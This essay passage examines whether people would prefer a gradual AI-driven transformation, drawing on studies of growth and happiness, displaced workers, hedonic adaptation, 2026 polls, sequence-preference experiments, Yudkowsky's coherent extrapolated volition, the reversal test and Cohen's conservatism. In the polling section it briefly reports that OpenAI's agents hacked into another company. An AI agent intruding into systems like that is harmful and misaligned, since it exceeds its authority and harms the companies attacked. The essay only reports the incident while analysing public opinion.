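China avoids that problem because its incomes rose throughout. *China's Life Satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) combines several series of surveys from a period when consumption per person at least quadrupled. Satisfaction fell until the early 2000s and then partly recovered, and by 2010 it was probably no higher than in 1990. It fell most among the poorest third. Easterlin and his colleagues blame rising unemployment and the dismantling of a system that had given urban workers secure jobs, health care and pensions. A slower reform might have hurt less, but so might an equally fast one that replaced these protections before removing them.

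Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). They found that richer people are more satisfied than poorer people in the same country, that people in richer countries are more satisfied than people in poorer ones, and that satisfaction usually rises as a country grows richer. Japan had been a standard example of growth without happiness because satisfaction seemed flat during its long postwar boom. They noticed that the survey questions had changed several times, and that satisfaction rose with income in periods when the wording stayed the same.

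Japan's economy grew by around 10 percent a year in the 1960s while unemployment stayed very low. That rate doubles output about every seven years, which is far short of explosive growth, but it transformed the country within a generation. The comparison with China, where work was less secure, suggests that secure work may matter more to people than the rate of growth. An AI takeoff could bring rising incomes like Japan's and insecurity like China's, or much more of both.

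### Lost jobs and lost industries

The evidence of lasting loss is clearest for people who have to change jobs. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers were shrinking or closing. Five or six years later, they still earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. Many had skills and seniority that were of little use at another firm.

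These losses would have occurred even if each worker had been the only one in town to lose a job. To attribute losses to speed, we need to know whether they are larger when many people lose their jobs at once. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) provides some evidence. American men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the rest of their careers if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. The loss was therefore about twice as large when many other people were already looking for work. Some of that difference may reflect weak demand during recessions, which an economy booming because of AI might not have. But a boom would do little for these workers if employers wanted more AI and not more people.

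Imports from China did similar damage to whole districts. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared 722 local labour markets in the United States and found that places whose industries faced more competition from Chinese imports had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people who had left the workforce. The same economists later found that the harm was still visible in 2019, although the growth in imports had levelled off around 2010. By one estimate, the imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, which is less than 2 percent of the workforce, but the losses were heavily concentrated in certain places.

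A slower rise in imports would have let more of these workers retire before their factories closed. Better policy might also have helped, since the country as a whole gained from cheaper goods but did little to compensate the places that lost. It is worrying that a rich country handled a change of this size so poorly. A much larger share of the population does office work than worked in the industries that Chinese imports damaged. If AI replaced even a tenth of office workers within a few years, the shock would therefore be much larger and more sudden.

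### People get used to things

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is much more optimistic about adaptation. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects people to find new things to do and to want, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He observes that people are already used to talking with machines that would have amazed them not long ago. He also expects the world to grow rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before.

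Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's happiness to drift back towards its earlier level after good or bad events. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 others. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. The accident victims were less happy than either group, though less miserable than most people would expect. But the samples were small, and the researchers did not know how happy anyone had been beforehand.

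Later studies followed the same people for years. In Germany, Richard Lucas and his colleagues found that widows and widowers took seven or eight years on average to return to roughly their earlier level of satisfaction. People who had been unemployed did not fully recover their earlier satisfaction, even after they found new work. This exception to the general pattern of adaptation matters because the Adaptation premise is largely about work.

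Altman is right that people can get used to a new tool in months, but they still have to replace any income, skills or standing it takes from them. The Industrial Revolution is a mixed precedent. Later generations adapted, but most of England's handloom weavers did not, and their wages fell for decades while the textile industry grew.

### Could AI speed up adaptation?

The evidence so far comes from people who had to adapt without much help. AI might change that by teaching people new skills, advising them through a crisis, and helping them reach political decisions. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hopes that AI can help society anticipate such problems and restructure markets so that they work for everyone.

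Some early evidence supports this hope. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and his colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students lessons with a specially designed AI tutor and lessons in a well-run class. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues got a less encouraging result with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved many more problems, but on an exam without it they did 17 percent worse than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. An adult retraining in a hurry, perhaps while working, may well prefer the version that gives answers.

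AI can also help people deliberate. Michael Henry Tessler and his colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that read the opinions of a small group and drafted a statement the whole group might accept. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and views within the groups tended to move closer together. Such a system could help people find an acceptable policy faster. Legislators would still have to pass the policy and officials would still have to carry it out, and the people who benefit from the old rules would still have reason to resist.

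Amodei doubts that help will come soon enough to prevent serious harm to workers. He predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He notes that the share of Americans living on farms fell from about 90 percent 250 years ago to a few percent now, but people who left farming could move into factories and later into offices. With AI, he says, people will struggle both to adapt as their jobs change and to switch to new ones. Even renowned programmers increasingly say they feel behind.

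He also argues that AI is affecting many occupations at once. Someone who can no longer find entry-level work in finance would normally look to consulting or law, which need similar abilities, but AI may be learning to do all three. It may also learn whatever new jobs appear. Suppose a bookkeeper spends two years training as a financial analyst, and after eighteen months AI can do most of that work too. If an AI tutor cut the training to one year, she would get six months of useful work. Faster teaching therefore helps only if the new job lasts long enough to be worth training for.

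Amodei says that speed will make the transition unusually painful but will not prevent the labour market from eventually recovering. He was somewhat more hopeful in May, when, according to Fortune (2026), he put more emphasis on jobs changing and multiplying, because cheaper work can create more demand for it and because the parts of a job that only people can do become the bottleneck. He still warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies. His earlier view would support the Adaptation premise, at least for office workers, but his later view would support it only if the new jobs came too late for the people who lost the old ones.

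How well people adapt also depends on whether AI can help governments support workers before it can replace them. If AI can replace junior accountants in 2028 but cannot help governments design and run a good system of support until 2032, the accountants will struggle for the four years in between. There is no obvious reason to expect the help to come first. Companies have a strong incentive to buy AI that replaces workers as soon as it works, whereas a government has to agree on what it wants before it can use AI to support them.

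Some kinds of adaptation may remain slow even with excellent AI. A child born at the start of a three-year takeoff will be three when it ends, and no tutor can make her grow up faster. Her parents will have to raise her for a world they have little experience of themselves. Trust also takes time, because people learn whom to rely on partly by seeing how others behave over years, in bad times as well as good. AI could supply more evidence about a stranger or an institution, but people would need a reason to trust the AI.

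Elections usually come every four or five years, so a two-year takeoff could start and finish before voters had a chance to remove the government that handled it. A country could hold votes more often, and AI could help its citizens understand the issues, but they would still need time to see how a policy worked before judging it. Grief may be the hardest adjustment to speed up. An AI might be a very good counsellor and make grief easier to bear, but someone who has lost a husband or the work of a lifetime would still need time to learn to live with the loss, as the German widows and widowers did over seven or eight years.

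## Whether people prefer gradual change

People who could adapt to a fast takeoff might still not want one. The Preference premise is that people want gradual change and would still want it on reflection. Pollsters and experimenters can try to measure what people want now. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but it is much less clear that they object to the speed itself.

### Four attitudes behind "too fast"

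Suppose a bookkeeper tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast. She may prefer gradual change for its own sake, and would welcome a world where software keeps everyone's books if it arrived over twenty years rather than two. She may fear a particular danger, such as hackers using AI to empty her bank account. She may dislike the end state because she enjoys her trade and doesn't want it to disappear. Or she may want a say in decisions that a few companies are making without her.

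One way to tell these attitudes apart is to ask what would satisfy her. If she fears hackers, good evidence that her bank was secure would reassure her, however fast AI advanced. If she wants a say, a fair vote would satisfy her, even if the majority chose full speed. If she dislikes the end state, going slowly would only postpone something she does not want. She prefers gradual change for itself only if she would still want the change spread out when it was safe, welcome and approved by voters.

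People usually hold several of these attitudes at once, but the attitudes are worth separating because an AI that served human interests would have to respond to each differently. For instance, someone who wants a pause until better safeguards exist has not asked for slow change after that.

### How many people say it

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27 percent said the pace was "about right", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

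Democrats were more likely than Republicans to answer "too fast", by 76 percent to 54. Young people were also more likely to do so, with 70 percent of people under 30 giving that answer compared with 60 percent of people 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Pointer describes both groups as thinking that AI should be slowed, which goes slightly beyond the question. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose slowing it, perhaps because she expects China to carry on.

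These interviews took place at an anxious time, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company in July and just after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. But this news probably does not explain the majority. In February, before either event, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent said the pace was too fast. Another 19 percent said it was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow, and 16 percent were not sure.

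The age pattern varies more between polls than the total does. In a YouGov poll for the Economist in May, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving "too fast", and the share was highest among those aged 65 and over, at 79 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. Pew found hardly any difference between age groups, with a range of 61 to 65 percent, according to The Washington Stand (2026), an advocacy outlet. The polls disagree on whether older people object most, as one might expect if the answer reflected a settled dislike of change.

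It is also unclear how much people care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but the same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues. People elsewhere may give it more weight. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

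Polls outside the United States have mostly asked about pauses, risks and benefits. In mid-September, Public First surveyed adults in six Western countries for Politico, asking them to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is good enough now, and continuing it for the sake of significant further benefits. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between. Between 30 and 40 percent in each country wanted to continue. Neither option clearly fit people who wanted AI to keep improving, but more slowly.

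People in parts of Asia view AI much more favorably than Americans do. The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey in which large majorities in China (85 percent), India (80 percent) and Indonesia (77 percent) said the benefits of AI products and services outweigh the drawbacks, compared with only 38 percent in the United States. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. These answers are not about pace either, since a person can like AI and want it to arrive slowly. But they suggest that American attitudes are a poor guide to attitudes worldwide. China in particular is evidence against the view that people everywhere recoil from rapid change, because its people have lived through some of the fastest change in history and are among the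 most enthusiastic about AI.

### Which attitude the answers express

Much of the unease is about particular dangers. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that many jobs would disappear, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33 percent that humans would go extinct. In France, 62.3 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, according to Loupia (2026), *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*.

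Комсомольская правда's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that in a Russian poll of 1,800 adults in early November, 59 percent said fears of AI escaping human control were definitely or probably justified. The figure rose from 49 percent of people under 30 to 68 percent of those over 60. All of these respondents could in principle be content with a very fast takeoff if someone convinced them it was safe.

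Opinium's poll in Britain comes closer to separating two of the attitudes. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37 percent wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, while 18 percent wanted to stop developing them altogether. Safety researchers might one day provide the safeguards that the 37 percent wanted. The 18 percent may think no safeguards could ever be enough, or may not want to live with such systems however safe they are.

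Other surveys found more direct signs that people dislike where AI is heading. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 64.4 percent agreed that it would make it too difficult to say what is human. The objection to crossing boundaries applies to slow change almost as much as to fast change. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, and 71 percent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. Twenty years is long enough for many workers to retire, so people who dread this prospect are probably worried about more than how suddenly it happens.

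Polls also clearly show that people want a say in the future of AI. In the poll that Gold describes, voters agreed across party lines that the public should decide that future, not Silicon Valley billionaires. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans most wanted international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies to make decisions about advanced AI, with technology companies in fourth place. Both polls should be read with some caution, because the first was done for an organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate who had clashed with the AI industry, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. The institute also reports that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, but the question combined speed and regulation, so someone who cared only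 about regulation would have had good reason to say yes.

Three people interviewed by the Associated Press had different worries about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, feared that self-driving trucks would take his job. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, was frustrated that the president opposed regulating AI companies. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, worried that AI would weaken personal connections and make people lazy, but said "the speed doesn't really bother me". None of the three clearly wanted AI to bring the same changes at a later date.

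### AI development and daily life

Even someone who cares only about speed might answer a question about AI development without revealing how fast she wants her own life to change. She might think AI companies are moving recklessly but wish her doctor's surgery would adopt AI sooner. Someone else might be happy for researchers to go as fast as they like, as long as her town had decades to adapt to the results.

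People who say AI is developing "too fast" could mean too fast for Congress to pass laws, for engineers to test their models, for workers to retrain, or for their own comfort. They may not even think it is developing faster than last year. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 percent of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, but some of them may have welcomed that pace.

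Pew's regular question about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" gets closer. In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent felt both equally. The share who were mainly concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent the following summer, then stayed within two points of that for three years while many more people began using chatbots. If Americans mainly minded how quickly AI was entering their lives, we might have expected concern to keep rising. This is only weak evidence, though, because the question is about increased use rather than the speed of the increase.

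A better survey would describe a whole change and vary only how long it took. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group that AI will take over most office work in three years, and another that this will take thirty. Both groups would read that everyone keeps their income, that independent inspectors consider the systems safe, and that voters have approved the plan. If the thirty-year group liked its version better, the difference would almost entirely reflect a preference for gradual change. Including the option "never" would help identify people who object to the end state.

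### Experiments on sequences

Psychologists and economists have run experiments with a similar structure, though about much smaller matters. In *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?* (1991), George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman asked 80 visitors to a Chicago museum to compare jobs that differed only in how the same total pay was spread over several years. Pay rose in some of the jobs, stayed level in one and fell in one.

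Standard economic reasoning favours falling pay, because money that arrives early can earn interest. In a simplified example with 5 percent interest, yearly payments of $30,000, $25,000 and $20,000 are worth about $930 more at the start than the same payments in reverse order. A worker who wanted their spending to rise each year could take the falling pay, save some of it and have more to spend overall. Most of the visitors preferred rising pay anyway. The preference was weaker when the money came from rent instead of wages, so part of the attraction may be that a rising wage feels like a sign of success at work.

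Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found the same tendency outside money in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993). Among people who liked French food better than Greek, 80 percent would rather have a free French dinner in one month than in two. But when offered one dinner of each kind, a month apart, 57 percent chose to have the French one second. People were also asked to schedule one weekend with friends and one with an unpleasant aunt. About nine in ten chose to see the aunt first if the visits were a week apart, but only about half did if they were six months apart. People seem to care about the order of events mainly when they think of them as belonging together.

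These experiments are good evidence that people like things to improve, and will sometimes give up a little money or wait a little longer for that improvement. But a fast takeoff that went well would also improve things, and quickly. In related studies from 1991, Christopher Hsee and Robert Abelson found that people expected to be more satisfied when a good outcome improved quickly than slowly.

The experiments also keep the total fixed, which a takeoff would not. Suppose a $40,000 salary will triple to $120,000, either by rising $8,000 a year for ten years or by rising $40,000 a year for two years and then staying level. Over eleven years, including the starting year, the slow path pays $880,000 and the fast path pays $1.2 million. Someone who chose the slow path would give up $320,000 to get a raise every year, and neither study shows that people would give up that much.

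Loewenstein and Prelec's finding that people often like to spread treats out, rather than have them close together, supports a preference for gradual change more directly. Someone who will see only so many wonderful new things in her life may prefer not to get them all in the same three years. But the finding is about the timing of pleasant evenings, so it is weak evidence about how quickly people want whole occupations and customs to change.

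### The pull of the status quo

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser studied a different reason for resisting change in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In one questionnaire, people imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four investments, such as shares in a moderately risky company or government bonds. Some read that they had inherited cash, while others read that the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four and that moving it would cost almost nothing. People were more likely to choose an investment when much of the money was already in it.

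Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same pattern in real decisions. When Harvard University offered its staff new health insurance plans, recent hires were much more likely to choose them than longtime staff who already had a plan. The questionnaire isolates the preference for an existing option better, because it assigned that option at random and removed the burden of switching. The Harvard choices had real consequences, but an employee might have kept an old plan just to keep her doctor.

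Neither design measures a preference about speed, because participants could only switch at once or stay put. Someone attached to the status quo might resist a thirty-year change as firmly as a three-year one. She might also defend the new arrangement once it became the status quo. If gradual change overcomes this attachment, it may be because each step is too small to notice. That would explain why people tolerate slow change, but not why they would prefer it. Whether the attachment is a mistake depends on what people would want after thinking it over.

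### Would anyone refuse a tripled income?

One reader of *Against Explosive Growth* replied that people like explosive growth when it happens to them. The reader asked whether someone who earns $100,000 a year and will earn $300,000 in two years would try to slow this down. The reader accepted that people might try to stop explosive growth because economic shocks frighten them. But the reader argued that for an individual, explosive growth amounts to a large and rapid rise in income, which would delight most people unless they saw a grave risk attached. The reader concluded that people who follow their own interests will mostly favour explosive growth. The example is about the right size for explosive growth, since tripling in two years means growth of 73 percent a year.

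The post's author answered that the raise would probably come with the end of work and of earning one's place in a community. Free and effortless substitutes would replace much of what people now get from one another through gifts and favours, and the author did not want to know what this would do to friendship and family. The author added that people already give up large gains in income to keep a familiar social order, such as conservatives in declining industrial regions who do not move to richer coastal cities, but admitted to not having studied this example closely. The example is weak because coastal rents are high and moving is risky. Many of those who stay may also have ageing parents nearby, which would show that they value something above income but not that they dislike rapid change.

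Each side is right about some cases, and changing one thing at a time makes it easier to see which. Suppose Maria, a bookkeeper in a small town, earns $40,000 a year. A client gives her a share of his fast-growing business, and within two years her income has tripled. She keeps her job, her friends and her standing in the town, and she can now afford the house by the river. Few people in her place would want the money to come more slowly.

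Next, suppose that everyone's income triples while work goes on as before. Maria can still buy better food and a better car, but her neighbours can now bid three times as much for the house by the river. For many people, a private raise is attractive partly because others do not get one. In a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, about half of the respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000 than $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both places.

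Now suppose that everyone's income triples because AI does all the work, and that Maria receives hers as a monthly payment. Her clients no longer need her. Her neighbour used to bring her firewood in return for help with his taxes, but machines now provide both. The author is right that this is much more than a raise, and Maria could sensibly accept a private windfall but vote against this change. Evidence from lottery winners fits this view. David Cesarini and his colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1 percent of the prize, so most people who come into money do not use it to stop working. They can take the money and keep their old place in the world, which may be why a windfall is so easy to welcome.

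Americans already seem to distinguish what AI does for them from what it does to everyone. In the poll that The Pulse of NH describes, 57 percent said that AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said that it was good for them personally, so at least 7 percent hold both views, and probably many more do. People who expect to gain from AI are also keener on it. The Korea Times cites a 2025 poll that asked Americans whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. In households with incomes above $200,000, 60 percent expected more good, compared with 26 percent in those with incomes below $50,000. So the reader can't safely infer what people would accept for everyone from what each person would accept for herself.

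But the reply does not establish a preference for gradual change either. If the same change took forty years, Maria could work until she retired while the machines gradually took over. If she is troubled by a world in which nobody needs anybody, the delay would only leave that world to her daughter, so her objection is to the end state. If she says instead that she could welcome this future as long as it came slowly, she does want gradual change in the sense the premise requires.

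Maria might also want different changes to come at different speeds. She could reasonably want the money soon, a cure for her brother's illness even sooner, and the other changes spread over forty years. Polls about the pace of AI as a whole don't let people give that answer, which may be a common one.

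## Whether that preference would survive reflection

Suppose Maria does want most changes spread over forty years. She may have thought hard about what makes a life go well, or she may be wrong about how long she would take to get used to something new. If people would drop such a wish once they knew the facts, an AI that slowed the world down to satisfy it would not be serving them well. The argument therefore appeals to people's reflective preferences as well as their present ones. *Against Explosive Growth* mentions two ways of finding reflective preferences, coherent extrapolated volition and a long reflection, and the difference between them matters for a question about speed.

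### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. A friend who knew where the diamond was and handed him box A would not have helped him.

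Yudkowsky wants an AI to work out the volition of humankind in a similar way. It would model what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. The strength of a wish would count as well as the number of people who shared it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent.

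Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to her present self. If Maria opposes fast change only because she wrongly thinks she would lose her house, the distance is short, since she would agree once someone showed her the facts. If she would stop caring about earning a living only after decades among people who had never had jobs, the distance is much greater. Yudkowsky suggested that distant volitions should carry more weight as warnings than as instructions. Under that rule, future selves who would regret a rapid transformation could block it more easily than those who would enjoy it could bring it about. However, he decided within two days that the rule described a pleasant society to live in and did not belong in the AI's starting instructions.

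In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines humanity first making itself safe from extinction and then undertaking a long reflection, in which living people work out what they want before doing anything irreversible. This could last for centuries, whereas an AI might calculate our extrapolated volition in a week.

Only the half of the thought experiment in *Against Explosive Growth* that uses coherent extrapolated volition tests whether people would want gradual change on reflection. In the other half, humanity deliberates for a century and avoids drastic change in the meantime, so there would be no explosive growth this century even if people decided at the end that they wanted to grow as fast as possible.

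Yudkowsky discouraged guesses about what humanity's volition would contain, but he did advise humanity to "take it sloooow" after AI had surpassed it. He offered this as a personal opinion and joked that it made him a Neanderthal conservative. He also guessed that people would want an AI to give civilization emergency first aid and leave them to decide the rest of their future. Maria's brother could then be cured at once, while her town changed at whatever speed its people chose.

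Reflection might not lead people to agree about speed. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. A dying man of thirty and a healthy villager of seventy might likewise disagree about speed however long they thought about it. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and says that an AI must not invent an answer in that case. The Preference premise would then be true of many people but not of humanity as a whole.

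### The reversal test

A preference may be mistaken because of status quo bias, which experiments have found in many ordinary choices. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define it as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Under their test, someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would also be bad, has to explain why the present level is near the best one. If she cannot, she is probably biased. Their main example is human intelligence. Many people think that safely making everyone cleverer would have bad results, but hardly anyone wants to make everyone a little less clever.

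The same question applies to pace. Suppose someone thinks world output would grow too fast if it doubled every ten years instead of every 15, and too slowly if it doubled every 25. Nobody chose the present rate, which is a by-product of population, investment and invention, so it would be quite a coincidence if it were the best one. For most of history, output took centuries to double, so a cautious person in 1700 could have defended a much slower pace in the same way.

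But there are two easy ways to pass the test. One is to say that the world already changes too fast. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer from the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement and also seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children's traits. The other is to welcome a moderate acceleration and reject a huge one. Doubling every year would be fifteen times as fast as today, and Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain the best value. Someone with no bias towards the present could therefore want output to double every eight years and still regard yearly doubling as a disaster. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe.

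The test also applies only to judgements about what is best, not to personal tastes. Bostrom and Ord concede that students who refused to swap a mug they had just received may simply have become fond of it, which is not an error. Likewise, if Maria simply likes a slow life, she doesn't need to justify that preference.

### Four answers to the test

Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons why the present level of something might be worth keeping. They reject all four in the case of intelligence, but some of them are stronger in the case of the pace of change.

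The first reason is evolutionary adaptation, which gives little support for today's pace of change. Evolution may have fitted us to a certain pace, as it has fitted the size of the heart to the size of the body, but our ancestors evolved in a world that changed far more slowly.

A second answer appeals to the interests of people who already exist. A very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person she was before. Bostrom and Ord reply that children also change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. But children change over nearly two decades. A six-year-old who woke up with an adult's mind would have missed most of what makes growing up good, so the comparison suggests that speed can matter even when the end result is welcome.

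A third answer is that slow change is less risky, because it gives people a chance to stop if something goes wrong. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone is not a reason to avoid change, because the results might also be much better than expected, and greater intelligence could help people deal with other dangers. A preference based on risk could also weaken on reflection, because people would have less uncertainty to fear as they learned what the change would bring. An AI would still have reason to be careful if it could not predict the results either.

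Transition costs are the most promising answer. The metric system is better than American units, but the transition costs might outweigh the benefits for the United States. Bostrom and Ord reply that society would bear the transition costs of raising intelligence only once and would keep the benefits permanently. That reply does not apply to the pace of change. If output doubles every year for a decade, people have to adjust again each year, and the costs continue for as long as the rapid change does.

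Someone who gives this answer wants gradual change because fast change does damage, so her preference depends on the Adaptation premise. If AI made adjustment painless, her reason would disappear. On reflection, she might also lower her estimate of the damage, since Bostrom and Ord cite evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions will last. But the German data on unemployment suggest that some of the damage lasts.

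Bostrom and Ord propose a double reversal test to deal with transition costs. In their example, a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and doctors offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than people are today. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this. If the increase in intelligence is good in this case, despite any costs of getting used to it, the therapy would probably have been good even without the poison.

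The double reversal test gives a less clear answer when applied to the pace of progress. Suppose research suddenly becomes harder, and governments use AI to keep progress at its present speed. Later the obstacle vanishes, and progress will go twice as fast unless people cut back on AI. Most people would probably see no reason to cut back, which is some reason to use AI to double the pace today. Now suppose the obstacle was so large that progress becomes fifteen times as fast when it vanishes. Many sensible people would want to slow down, at least for a while, and this would not be absurd the way poisoning a reservoir is. The test therefore supports going somewhat faster than now, but it does not show that a preference against explosive growth is a bias.

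### Keeping what is already valuable

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues that it can be reasonable to keep something valuable even when one could replace it with something more valuable. He gives two main reasons. The first is that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value it contains. In his view, someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one valued the first only for the beauty it contained. The second is that we can value a thing because of its special relation to us. He also suggests, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

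Cohen did not claim that existing things should always be preserved. A review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes his bias toward them as non-absolute, and *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes a draft in which he declines to say how much weight it should have against other considerations. A person could therefore agree with Cohen and still give up an old way of life for a cure for cancer.

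Other philosophers have questioned the principle itself. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that nobody has reason to preserve a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it, and that a sandcastle does not have to last forever. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who want to produce the most value can explain many of Cohen's examples, because an object's history can itself make it more valuable, so the old statue may have been the better one.

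Even if Cohen is right, his principle concerns whether to replace things, not how quickly. A village that disappears over a century is just as lost as one that disappears in a year. Nebel also objects that if Cohen's own college, All Souls, changed completely and could then change back, a principle that protects whatever exists would give some reason to keep the new version. After a fast takeoff, the same principle would start to protect the new world.

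A view that Nebel attributes to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler bears more directly on speed. On this view, we have reason to preserve the valuable things that we ourselves value. Valuing something requires being attached to it, and we can become attached only to things we know. Nobody can yet be attached to the institutions or customs that might exist after a takeoff. If change is gradual, old and new exist side by side, so people can become attached to the new before they lose the old. A fast takeoff may force them to give up nearly everything they are attached to while the replacements are still strange to them. This is a good reason to want gradual change, and greater knowledge would not necessarily remove it, because knowing about new institutions and customs is different from having lived with them.

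### Lives that keep getting better

Yudkowsky gave a different reason for patience in his essays on what he called Fun Theory, published mostly in late 2008 and early 2009. In them he discusses what would make life worth living after technology had solved our present problems. He thought that a good life should keep improving instead of reaching its peak at once, since people get used to their circumstances. He also thought that people should become more intelligent, but only as fast as they could absorb the change. In one essay he complains that a computer game spoiled the pleasure of discovering new abilities by showing players all of them at the start.

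The experiments on wages and French dinners suggest that people already like things to improve over time and like to spread treats out. Fun Theory adds a reason they might be right, which is that someone with a thousand years ahead of her would be foolish to use up every new pleasure in the first three.

But most people alive today do not have a thousand years. If improvements are spread over a century, a woman of eighty will get very few of them. A reader of *Against Explosive Growth* argued that the problems caused by a sudden transformation are not a compelling reason to preserve death. The reader wanted immediate access to technology from the distant future that would prevent death, even if it did little else for a while. People would then have time to take everything else slowly. If people would agree on reflection, they would want very fast change in medicine but gradual change in most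 of life.

### Hanson on values that change

The economist Robin Hanson thinks rapid change would leave people at odds with their descendants even without AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that the world should slow down the development of powerful AI until researchers knew how to give it stable and desirable goals. In his reply, which appears in full in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson treats their concern as an old fear about future generations.

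Hanson starts from three long trends. Humanity's power has grown. That growth has sped up, mainly in a few big jumps such as the beginnings of farming and industry. Human values have also changed, and they changed faster when power grew faster. Since lifespans have not shortened, each person now lives through more change in values than her ancestors did. Older people increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. He thinks it hardly matters whether these newcomers are machines or humans.

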